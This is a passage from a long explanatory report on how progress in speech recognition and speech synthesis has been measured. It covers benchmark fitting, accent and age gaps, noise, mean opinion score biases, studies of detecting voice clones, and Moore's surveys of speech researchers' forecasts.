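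In the second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced the numbers in some recordings and counted how often the models still wrote the right number. On LibriSpeech, some of the best models did so in 30% to 40% of cases. That rate alone proves little, because a model can guess some numbers from the rest of the sentence. But several models recovered fewer numbers from newly recorded audiobooks. For some, the advantage of hearing the surrounding speech nearly disappeared when an unfamiliar synthetic voice read the same text. These models had apparently learned something about the benchmark's recordings that helped them guess.

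In the third test, the sound fits two spellings equally well. LibriSpeech's transcripts use "Mister" and VoxPopuli's use "Mr". A recogniser that always used the same spelling would match only one collection, but six of the 11 recognisers switched spelling to match the collection more often than chance would predict.

The models could still recognize the words. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip, five of the models that had been reproducing its mistakes largely stopped. Adding real VoxPopuli audio to a synthetic clip made the mistakes more common. The models seem to detect the kind of recording and follow its conventions.

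If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of those mistakes will have a word error rate about 0.9 percentage points lower than a model that reproduces none. On VoxPopuli, that could account for much of the gap between the leading models and the rest. Averaged over eight test sets, the advantage is only about 0.1 points, although the models may fit other test sets as well. Benchmark fitting can therefore decide which model ranks first, but on this evidence it can't explain most of the improvement since 2017.

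Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the models come to reproduce mistakes. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in the training set of the version most people download, but the models reproduced mistakes no more often for those speakers than for others. Most of the models that did it most often had been trained on less than a million hours of speech. Qwen3-ASR, which was trained on 40 million, rarely did it.

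To address the risk, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced 11 hidden test sets of scripted and conversational English from Australia, Britain, Canada, India and the United States. The company publishes only averages over groups of these sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one accent or supplier. In July, including the hidden sets moved Zoom's recogniser from fourth place to first, but the previous leader fell by only one place. If that model's score had depended mainly on familiarity with the public tests, it should have dropped much further.

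### Accents, ages and languages

An average error rate can also be low because the test includes few of the people whom recognisers understand badly. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from the recognisers' models of sound rather than from differences in grammar or vocabulary.

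Radford and colleagues reported a WER of 16.2% for Whisper on interviews from the collection that had supplied Koenecke's Black speakers. The excerpts and scoring rules were different, but differences in scoring are unlikely to explain such a large drop. We can't tell from this whether the gap between the groups has closed, because Whisper's test had no matching white speakers. The Open ASR Leaderboard now includes 159 hours of these interviews in its ranking for long recordings, again without a matched comparison group.

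The older figures for other groups were worse. Beaver cites average WERs of 32% to 59% for people speaking a second language to commercial services in 2021, and of 78% to 89% for people with speech disorders. Hugging Face's hidden sets now test some accents, and the company announced two more in November (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). But most of the hidden sets contain the accents of native English speakers, so they don't replace the studies that Beaver cites.

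Age, which Hannun also listed, still greatly affects accuracy. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a recogniser built from the winning entries in a competition on children's speech. Its WER is 5% for children aged 12 and over, about 10% for those aged five to 11, and 31% for three- and four-year-olds. The leading open alternatives make roughly twice as many errors.

For languages other than English, the score depends heavily on whether people are reading or talking. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 has an average WER of 2.67% on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese in the Open ASR Leaderboard, where all the recordings are of people reading aloud. The same model scored 10.6%, the best result among 15 commercial systems, on real two-person conversations in 22 languages, including Vietnamese and several kinds of Latin American Spanish. Humyn Labs (2026), which published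 the conversation test, sells voice data to AI companies and so gains from showing that the existing data is inadequate.

### Noise, distance and several voices

Machines have now beaten people at recognising speech in noise under some conditions. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with several recognisers. The test sentences were mixed, at different levels, with either pub noise or a steady noise with the same frequency balance as speech, and some of the recorded speakers wore face masks. People did better than every recogniser except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in every condition except pub noise.

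That is a strong result, because the listeners and the machine heard the same recordings. But pub noise is the more natural of the two, and it contains other people's voices, which are harder to ignore than a steady hiss. The errors also differed. Listeners who missed part of a sentence often wrote only a fragment, whereas Whisper tended to fill the gap, producing a complete sentence that could be quite wrong.

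Distance from the microphone remains a problem. IBM's George Saon compared recordings of the same meetings from headsets and from microphones further away. *Beyond the Lab* (Pind, 2026) reports that the distant recordings produced about 2.5 to 4 times as many errors, depending on the recogniser. Cohere's recogniser has a WER of 8.13% on the headset recordings. If the same range applied to it, its WER on the distant recordings would be between 20% and 33%. The best systems in NIST's 2007 meeting tests had WERs above 40%, so the error rate has probably fallen substantially in 19 years, but by much less than on telephone calls.

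Pind runs Treble Technologies, which sells software for simulating sound in rooms and started a ranking of speech recognition systems on distant speech with Hugging Face in 2026. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a set of notes on the project, describes how Treble took 2,000 speech samples from a room without echoes and simulated how each would sound in one of 14 furnished rooms, from bathrooms to restaurants, with up to three sources of noise. At the noisiest of the three levels, the speech has less than four times the power of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio below 6 decibels). Error rates there are consistently several times higher than for the same speech close to the microphone. The test's realism depends on the simulation, and Treble includes laboratory measurements so that others can check it.

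The evidence is thinnest on people talking at once. According to the notes, Treble plans to add tests with several speakers but has not yet done so. The Open ASR Leaderboard includes meetings but doesn't separately score overlapping voices or identifying who said what. Some recognisers released in 2026 label the speakers in their transcripts, but neither ranking shows how accurately they do this when people interrupt each other, so this item on Hannun's list remains open.

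### Errors that change the meaning

In December 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added a test of words that have to be exactly right. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 items such as email addresses, dates, file paths, phone numbers and amounts of money. A language model judges whether each item's correct value can be recovered from the transcript, so a spelled-out symbol counts as much as the symbol itself.

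Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER of about 10% on these recordings, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31% of the 1,482 values and Parakeet's 78.81%. Whisper lost about 188 values and Parakeet about 314. Hannun had warned that WER would not show this kind of difference.

Street names are harder still. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded people from varied language backgrounds in the United States saying the names of US streets. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, which had an average error rate of 44%. They also calculated that the mistakes would send a driver twice as far from the right place when the speaker's main language was not English as when it was.

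Street names are hard to recognize because the rest of the sentence gives few clues to them. Someone who says "I'm on" could finish with almost any street name, and many are rare or from another language. The 44% is therefore not comparable to a WER of 5% on parliamentary speeches. But a taxi service or an ambulance dispatcher needs the name and can manage without most of the other words.

The failure also seems fairly easy to reduce. Zhou and colleagues used speech synthesis to produce varied pronunciations of names, then trained the models further on fewer than 1,000 of these examples. For speakers whose main language was not English, accuracy rose by nearly 60% relative to the original models. A gain of that size would take a model from getting half the names right to almost four in five.

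Some newer recognisers can produce text when nobody is speaking, because their decoders predict each word partly from the previous ones. Koenecke and colleagues examined this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they introduced violence or a false medical detail. Invented text was more common for the speakers with aphasia.

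Such an error barely raises WER. Older recognisers also made mistakes on silent audio, but a reader could often see that the output was nonsense. A fluent invented sentence is harder to notice. Cohere warns users that its recogniser is prone to transcribing silence.

### Speed and cost

Progress is clearest in speed. Beaver reports that Microsoft's 2016 system took 1.38 times as long as the recording, or about 83 minutes for an hour of speech. According to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, OpenAI's GPT Transcribe needs less than two minutes for an hour of speech and has a WER of 3.31% on Artificial Analysis's ranking. It costs $0.0045 per minute of audio, while Rev charged $1.25 per minute for human transcription when Faria and colleagues compared the services in 2022.

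Parakeet can transcribe an hour of audio in about a second on a data-centre processor when it processes many recordings at once. Its decoder is much simpler than a language model, and Srivastav and colleagues found that designs of this type trade some accuracy for speed.

Hannun complained about delay, and a system that processes thousands of hours of audio a day can still keep each speaker waiting. NVIDIA reports a delay of 0.04 seconds for its voice software with one speaker and 0.067 seconds with 64 at once. These are the company's own figures, but they fall within the tens of milliseconds that Hannun mentioned. Recognisers that transcribe speech while a person is still talking tend to be somewhat less accurate because they can't use the words that come next. Mistral's Voxtral Realtime, for example, has a WER of 7.68% on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

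### Whether these demands move the goalposts

Asking recognisers to handle accents, noise and distant microphones doesn't move the goalposts. Hannun and Microsoft both made these demands in 2017, and NIST was already testing recognisers on distant microphones in 2007. Someone who complains in 2026 that a recogniser fails in a meeting room is repeating an old demand that machines have only partly met. Handling overlapping speech is another such demand, and overlap was one reason the meetings in NIST's tests were so difficult.

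The demand for new domains is easier to abuse. Some dialect, profession or age group will always be untested, so a critic could use this demand to postpone success forever. Hannun did list the speaker's age, but adults often can't understand three-year-olds either, so a 31% error rate on their speech doesn't show how far the machine is from a human listener.

Many of the newer tests, including the Open ASR Leaderboard, Treble's ranking and Voice Code Bench, compare machines with one another and give no score for people. They show where recognisers fail, but not whether people would succeed. Adding human scores wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Hannun reproduced a comparison in which human transcribers did worse on other accents than on American ones, and he suspected that this was because most of the transcribers were American. A fair test of Scottish speech, for example, would need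 Scottish listeners.

Critics were complaining about errors in important words before the parity claim, including Baker and colleagues in 2009 and Fortner in 2010. But the particular tests are new, and their designers chose words they expected to be difficult. A company can reasonably use the street-name result to decide whether to trust a recogniser with addresses. Citing the 44% as evidence that recognition of conversation had not improved would be moving the goalposts, because nobody had offered street names as the test of conversational recognition.

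Machines have largely met the standard Hannun set for speed. The critics of 2026 complain about accuracy and have not proposed a stricter standard for speed.

The demand for secret test sets came after recognisers had reached very low error rates on the public ones. The change is still fair because Lebryk and colleagues showed that part of a model's score can come from reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts. Hugging Face also still ranks models on only the public recordings by default, and visitors can add the hidden ones to see which positions change.

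## Synthetic speech and listeners' ratings

Synthetic speech has no counterpart to the word error rate (WER), because listeners accept many readings of the same sentence. A person reading "I never said she took it" aloud can stress any of several words, speak quickly or slowly, and end on a rising or falling pitch.

Researchers have tried to score synthetic speech by comparing it with a recording of a person reading the same text. In *A review on subjective and objective evaluation of synthetic speech*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe tests of one such measure, PESQ, which engineers had designed to detect damage to speech on telephone lines. In a 2005 study of single words from three synthesisers, PESQ agreed almost perfectly with listeners' ratings, with a correlation of 0.99. In 2011 other researchers tried it on whole sentences from a wider range of systems, and the correlation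 was 0.17. They suspected that differences in timing had lowered the correlation, but cutting the sentences into words didn't help. By 2015 a third study had found a correlation close to zero.

WER has one use in synthesis, which is measuring whether people can make out the words. Listeners write down the sentences they hear. These are often grammatical nonsense, such as "the loud shelf drank the road", so that listeners can't guess a word from its context. But a voice can be clear and still sound like a robot. In 1980 researchers played passages from MITalk, an early synthesiser, and asked listeners questions about the content. Their answers didn't distinguish MITalk from a human reader. This comprehension test was therefore already saturated when few people would have mistaken a synthesiser for a person. Researchers set a harder standard when they later began to ask whether a voice sounded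 natural, but the old test could no longer measure improvement.

### How a listening test works

The usual measure of naturalness is the mean opinion score (MOS), an average of listeners' ratings of each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical test of Google DeepMind's synthesiser of the same name. The researchers chose 100 sentences that were not in its training data. Paid native speakers, recruited online, heard one clip at a time without knowing its source, and eight people rated each clip. The researchers discarded about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not worn headphones. Other researchers include recordings that any attentive listener should rate highly, and exclude anyone who doesn't.

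Comparative tests give listeners an easier task. In a paired comparison, listeners hear two versions of the same sentence and pick the better one. This reveals smaller differences than MOS does, but comparing 20 systems takes 190 pairings. In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), listeners get several versions of a sentence at once and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is an unlabeled recording of a person, which listeners have to identify.

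A MOS can hide disagreement, because a system scores 3 whether every listener rates it 3 or half rate it 1 and half rate it 5. Small tests are also unreliable. Cooper and colleagues cite an analysis in which results became stable only with at least 30 listeners, and two 2023 studies which found that the usual margins of error for MOS are too narrow. One reason is that each listener rates many clips, so the ratings aren't independent.

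### Rules, recordings and statistics

In the 1980s many synthesisers produced speech entirely by rule. When a person speaks, the vocal cords buzz or the breath hisses, and the throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, which phoneticians call formants. Moving the tongue and lips shifts the formants, which changes the vowel. A formant synthesiser imitates this by generating a buzz or hiss and passing it through filters. Rules written by experts set the filters for each speech sound and for the transitions between sounds. MITalk and the commercial product DECtalk both worked this way. The method needs no stored recordings, but the speech sounds plainly artificial.

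Concatenative synthesis builds new sentences from recordings of a speaker. Developers cut the recordings into short units, for example from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next, and a program selects and joins the units for each sentence. The units sound human because a person spoke them, but listeners can often hear the joins. Bell Laboratories had a system of this type in 1993, with units of one to five speech sounds. Its researchers had listeners point to the words that sounded wrong, so that they could find bad units and record them again. As computers gained storage, developers could keep larger collections and use longer units, which meant fewer joins.

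Statistical parametric synthesis stores a description of the voice instead of the recordings. For roughly every five milliseconds of the speaker's recordings, a program extracts numbers that describe the pitch, the breathiness and the shape of the vocal tract. A statistical model learns which numbers go with which speech sounds in which positions. To read a new text, the system uses the model to predict the numbers and a vocoder program to turn them into sound. Such a system takes up little memory, and engineers can alter its voice by changing the numbers. But the vocoder introduces faults, and the model's predictions tend towards the average of the examples, which smooths away detail and makes the speech sound muffled.

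Since 2005, researchers have compared text-to-speech systems in the Blizzard Challenge, a competition held almost every year. Each team builds a voice from the same recordings, and the same listeners judge all the results. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (2014) traces the idea to the shared tests in speech recognition. During the competition's first decade, listeners never judged any synthesiser as natural as the recorded speaker, although they could understand some synthesisers equally well in quiet conditions.

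### Neural networks that produce the sound

WaveNet did away with the vocoder. Digital audio is a long series of numbers, at least 16,000 for each second of speech, and WaveNet generates them one at a time. It treats the probability of a whole recording as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is one of the numbers, rounded to one of 256 levels. A neural network estimates how probable each level is, given the numbers so far. The program picks a level at random according to those probabilities, then feeds it back in to predict the next. In practice, the network could use only the previous 240 milliseconds, or about 3,800 numbers. To make it read a text, van den Oord and colleagues also gave it a description of the speech sounds and the intended pitch. Without the pitch, it sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because 240 milliseconds is too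 short to track how pitch changes over a sentence.

Tacotron 2, which Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, also removed most of the hand-built analysis of the text. One network predicts a spectrogram from the letters, which is a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. The network tracks its position in the text as it goes. A modified WaveNet then turns the spectrogram into sound. The system learned from 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker.

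Google's researchers tested the older methods alongside the new ones in both years. These are the scores for US English:

| Source of the speech | MOS in the 2016 test | MOS in the 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parametric system | 3.67 | 3.49 |
| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 4.17 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Tacotron 2 | – | 4.53 |
| Recorded human speech | 4.55 | 4.58 |

In Mandarin Chinese, WaveNet had a MOS of 4.08 and recorded speech 4.21.

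Van den Oord and colleagues reported that WaveNet had reduced the gap between the best synthetic English and human speech by 51%. The same calculation gives 42% for the 2017 test. That test used a slightly modified version of WaveNet and, unlike the earlier one, let listeners give half points. The share of the gap that a system closes is therefore not a fixed quantity.

Tacotron 2's rating came within 0.06 points of the recordings' rating, less than the margin of error. But Shen and colleagues also played each synthetic sentence alongside its recording and asked listeners to score the synthetic version from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average was −0.27, a small but statistically significant preference for the recordings. The listeners' comments suggest that occasional mispronunciations were the main reason. In a different set of 100 synthetic sentences, the researchers counted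 six with mispronunciations and 23 with unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch.

Both systems needed many hours of speech from one person to reach these scores, but voice cloning needs far less. Van den Oord and colleagues had already found that a single WaveNet could produce speech in any of 109 voices if they specified the speaker. In one common cloning design, a network trained on many speakers condenses a short recording of a new voice into a list of numbers, which the synthesiser uses in place of a speaker's name. Other systems treat the recording as the start of an utterance and continue it in the same voice.

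By 2024, a company called ElevenLabs offered voice cloning to consumers for as little as $5 a month. In January of that year, voters in New Hampshire received a 40-second phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. The man who made the clone had used ElevenLabs.

### Old voices before new listeners

WaveNet received a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.21 in English in 2016, and recorded human speech received the same score in the Blizzard Challenge of 2021. The equal scores do not show that WaveNet was as natural as the human speaker, because listeners in the two tests heard different material and compared it with different things.

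In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older method from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, three systems in all, and asked new listeners to rate them alongside four modern systems that used neural networks. Listeners rated the modern systems as more natural than the old ones but less natural than the human voice. The three old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

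The old systems ranked in the same order, but one of the differences between them was no longer statistically significant. With much better voices in the test, listeners used less of the scale to separate the poor ones.

Listeners' standards rose although no critic had announced a new test. They used the same five-point scale as the listeners of 2013 but gave the same systems lower marks. Chatbot Arena voters similarly became harsher towards language models that had not changed, but here the likely cause is easier to identify. The test also included modern systems, so listeners could hear how much better a synthetic voice could be.

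Years of using talking phones and speakers may also have raised people's expectations. The 2022 result alone can't separate that effect from the effect of the other voices in the test. Le Maguer and colleagues later ran four experiments based on the same challenge. According to ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, they found that a system's MOS changes when better or worse systems are included in the test. They recommend more robust methods, such as MUSHRA, until researchers develop something more informative.

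### How the range of voices changes the score

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, whatever they hear. Psychologists call this range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) set out to measure it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started from a large test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 voices, both synthetic and human, from more than a decade of competitions. They ran four new tests with 200 other listeners. The first used the better half of the voices, the second used the best quarter, and so on until the fourth, which used only the top 11, five of them human.

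When listeners heard only the top 11 voices, they gave many 1s, although nobody had given any of those voices a 1 in the original test. One synthesiser from 2011 lost 1.28 points, and in each of the other new tests at least one system lost about a point. Some of the drop was probably luck, since systems that happened to get generous ratings the first time were more likely to be selected. The listeners also kept some sense of absolute quality, because they still gave high marks more often than low ones.

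The narrower tests found differences that the wide one had missed. Of the 55 possible pairs among 11 voices, only two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 when listeners heard those voices by themselves. Including some very bad synthesisers in a test can therefore make a good synthesiser look closer to human than it is.

A history of progress based on MOS can mislead in two ways. If listeners rate each year's best system mainly against other good systems, its score may stay near 4 for a decade while the voices improve greatly. If a company tests a new system against weak ones, the score exaggerates how close it is to a human voice. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2's reported MOS was 4.53 at first, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They stress that these figures aren't comparable because the listeners, sentences and training data differed, but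 they suspect that better competing systems explain part of the fall.

Researchers had known for decades that listeners' ratings depend partly on what else is in the test. In a 1992 study of four Swedish synthesisers, the scores fell when the experimenters added natural speech, and the next year researchers at Bell Laboratories warned against comparing ratings from different tests. The mean opinion score (MOS) looks like an absolute scale because its points have names such as "good" and "excellent", which may be why people kept comparing scores across years.

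A test's ranking of systems is more dependable than its scores. Before studying the bias, Cooper and Yamagishi had collected the original ratings of the 187 voices for *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021). Systems from the same competition largely kept their order when listeners rated them again beside those from other years, although their scores changed. We can safely say that synthesis improved between 2013 and 2022, because the same listeners heard both generations and preferred the newer one. But the difference between two published scores does not measure how much it improved.

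### Longer passages and expressive speech

Most MOS tests use single sentences, which give a synthesiser little chance to go wrong because a sentence on its own can have almost any intonation. In a story or an argument, the right stress depends on what came before, and a voice that reads every sentence the same way soon becomes tiresome.

Google's *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (2019) describes experiments in which listeners rated sentences with and without the surrounding text, and the ratings changed with the method. Cooper and colleagues report that listeners in this work rated whole paragraphs of human speech higher than the same sentences heard one at a time, but rated whole paragraphs of synthetic speech lower. Testing isolated sentences therefore understated the gap between human and synthetic speech. That gap may well have narrowed since 2019.

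Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2021 follow-up, listeners gave different answers when asked whether a sentence was "appropriate" in its context instead of whether it was "natural". For example, a cheerful reading of bad news could sound natural but be inappropriate.

Emotional speech has been tested less than clear reading, but the demand for it predates recent critics. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2007 book chapter which predicted that tone of voice and emotional expression would become more important, and that researchers would need ways to evaluate them. At the time, synthetic speech still sounded much less natural than human speech, even on plain sentences.

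### Whether people can tell a clone from a person

Researchers can also ask listeners whether a voice is real instead of asking them to rate it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They supplied ElevenLabs with recordings of only two prompts from each person, which would be about ten seconds of speech at the average clip length.

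In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them real voices and half AI clones, and judged whether each was a person or AI. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones. The clones often passed as human, but less often than the real voices did.

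In the other experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI to them. When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, the typical listener said "same" in 83% of cases. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. The clones therefore usually convinced listeners who did not know the speaker. Friends or relatives, who were not tested, might be better at detecting them.

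Earlier studies had found accuracies of 70% to 80%, so clones may have become harder to detect. Barrington and colleagues point out that those studies didn't use the best commercial systems, and that two of them used only short sentences.

The clips in the main experiment averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer and unscripted ones. The published version of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* includes a small follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 new clips. Median accuracy was 56.7% when the speaker was reading, 76.7% when the speaker was talking freely, and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. Longer clips also tended to be more spontaneous, so the researchers could not establish how much length and spontaneity each contributed.

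Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, reported a better result for synthetic speech. They compared 40 human voices with 40 clones, and in a separate experiment with 40 AI voices that did not copy any particular person. Each voice read one sentence, and 50 listeners took part in each experiment. The clones could sound as real as the human voices. But the researchers found no sign of hyperrealism, an effect psychologists have observed with faces, in which people judge AI-generated pictures to be real more often than photographs.

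The design of this study favoured the clones. Lavan and colleagues made each one from about four minutes of speech, far more than Barrington and colleagues used. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, and chose human recordings without hesitations, to compare ideal examples of both kinds. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained mouth clicks, background noise and several "ums". The cleaning therefore removed some of the sounds that can help listeners recognise a real voice.

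Queen Mary University of London announced these findings under the headline *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, but the study supports that claim only for voice clones reading a single clean sentence.

Newer results are mixed. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people could tell real voices from AI-generated ones significantly better than chance. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners could not tell them apart. Brief training did not help, although it did change how their brains responded to the two kinds of voice. Results are likely to differ when each team chooses its own synthesiser, speakers and sentences.

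All these listeners knew what the experimenters wanted them to judge, or at least had reason to pay attention to it. Someone who answers the phone in a hurry is probably easier to fool. But a caller who has to keep up a conversation gives the listener more unscripted speech to judge than a five-second clip does.

### Whose voices the systems can produce

Of the 40 human voices Lavan and colleagues used, 36 had American or British accents, and the British accents were mostly from the south of England. Barrington and colleagues' speakers were all native English speakers living in the United States. Voice clones of people from Lagos or Mumbai may be less convincing.

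In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) examined this with voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify, another commercial service. They covered the five accents that both companies offered, labelled African, American, Australian, British and Indian. The "African" label covered more than one accent, since ElevenLabs' voices were all Nigerian while Speechify's represented Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania.

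The researchers first had 250 people rate the services' 58 ready-made voices. Another 250 heard cloned voices alongside the original recordings and rated how natural each sounded and how well the accent matched. Finally, the researchers played 26 people clones of their own voices and then interviewed them. The researchers found that quality differed between accents, and they argue that such services may reinforce the advantage of people who already speak in a favoured way.

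The ratings of the ready-made voices are the weaker part of this evidence. Participants heard only voices with their own accent, such as Indian or Australian. This is sensible because people know their own accent best, but it means that a lower score for one accent could come from a stricter group of listeners. Michel and colleagues also treat a MOS of 4.3 to 4.5 as "excellent", though Le Maguer and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust any fixed threshold. The clones provide a fairer comparison because the same person rated both the clone and the human original.

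### Which claims of human quality survive

Microsoft's entries in the Blizzard Challenge have come as close to a recorded speaker as any in the competition's published results. In 2021, listeners' ratings of the company's system did not differ significantly from their ratings of the speaker, according to *DelightfulTTS* (2021). The other systems scored well below it. *VRAIN-UPV MLLP's system for the Blizzard Challenge 2021* (2021) reports a mean opinion score of 4.21 for the recordings and 3.61 for a system in the group just below Microsoft's.

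But a test can miss a difference between two voices, as the 2023 challenge demonstrated. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's new system had a MOS of 4.3, against 4.4 for the recordings. In a MUSHRA test, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the same system scored 0.75 and the recordings 0.94. The gap was 2.5% of the scale in the first test and 19% in the second.

In the MUSHRA test, listeners could now compare several versions of a sentence directly, and they no longer heard the worst systems. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that two baseline systems had scored so low on MOS that the best systems' scores were squeezed together. The organisers therefore included only the top three or four systems.

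A machine can read a single sentence well enough for many listeners to take it for a person. Shen and colleagues' description of Tacotron 2 as "comparable" to professional recordings is fair for sentences rated one at a time, but their own side-by-side test rules out a stronger claim. For longer or spontaneous speech, the evidence still favours human speakers, though most of it concerns systems from 2024 or earlier and some comes from very small samples.

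Some researchers still avoid synthetic voices when they need realistic speech. For *RealityTest* (2026), a study of whether AI systems admit to being AI, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had people record their questions aloud to capture natural rhythm and hesitation, which the researchers said synthetic speech could not replicate. This is a professional judgement, not a measurement. A forecast that machines will produce speech indistinguishable from a voice actor's sets a higher standard than any of the tests described here, because an actor has to perform a text, not only read it clearly.

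## Forecasts whose wording was fixed in advance

In 1997 the speech researcher Roger Moore asked his colleagues when machines would transcribe speech as accurately as an average person. He asked the field's researchers again in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, using the same wording. Anyone can look up the old wording of a forecast like this, so nobody can raise its standard unnoticed. But people can still disagree about what the words require. Settling such a disagreement requires clear resolution criteria, meaning wording that determines whether the forecast event has happened.

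### Moore's surveys of speech researchers

Moore ran the surveys at a workshop on speech recognition that the engineering association IEEE holds every two years. Attendees received a list of statements and wrote the year they expected each to become true, or an X for "never". The twelve statements on the 1997 list included that most new computers would come with dictation software and that television captions would be automatic.

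The first survey took place in a good year for the field. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial dictation program to handle continuous speech, had come out that April. The answers were still so discouraging that the attendees, worried about how funding agencies might react, agreed not to publish them. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) finally reported them, together with those from the second survey.

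Moore kept the original twelve statements and added others, bringing the total to 30 by 2015. Moore and Marxer (2023) compare all five surveys in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. The table gives the median date for the original twelve statements together and for the one about human transcribers alone.

| Survey | Respondents | Twelve statements: median | "Never" | Equal to an average transcriber: median | "Never" |
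|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 17% | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 22% | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 28% | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 17% | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 2% | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2003 the answers moved about six years into the future, so the researchers thought they were no closer to these goals than before. In both surveys the most popular dates were about ten years away. The size of the shift depends on the statistic. The median moved by ten years, while the mean hardly changed (2056 and 2055). A few people had given dates such as 5001 and 10000 for the end of speech research, and one such answer affects the mean more than dozens of ordinary ones.

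Such a slide could mean that progress was slower than the researchers had expected. It could also mean that many of them had no real estimate and chose a date that sounded reasonable. Moore saw strong evidence that people put hard problems a fixed distance into the future. One respondent in 1997 made the same point as a joke, answering every statement with "in 10 years" and adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for another 25.

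Some of the 1997 dates were too early. The median respondent in 1997 expected most new computers to have dictation by 2000, but the median respondent in 2021 put the date at 2020. The 1997 respondents also expected voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007, and Moore and Marxer report that respondents did not accept that this had happened until 2021.

Several statements concern what people choose to use rather than what machines can do. Over the first four surveys, the predicted date by which automatic airline booking by telephone would be the norm slipped from 2007 to 2032, and the share of respondents who answered "never" rose from 5% to 41%. In Moore and Marxer's earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016), respondents explain that websites suit this task better. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about how well speech recognisers worked.

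The researchers were most pessimistic in 2009, shortly before Fortner published his essay. Neural networks were about to cut error rates by more than a quarter, but few people in the field saw how much its methods would change. In the 2009 survey, 29% said that most recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and 35% said the same of language models that count short sequences of words, but OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, uses neither.

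Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism. The best evidence for this is that "never" answers fell from 17% to 2%, and nobody still gave that answer about either of the old methods. But over six years, the overall median date slipped by five, from 2025 to 2030.

The 2021 sample was also very small. The workshop took place online that year and attracted many people, but only 21 answered the survey. They gave about six "never" answers in total to the twelve original statements, so a few more sceptics would have changed the results noticeably. However, 62% signed their names, compared with 11% in 2015, which suggests that they took the questions seriously.

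### What counts as an average transcriber

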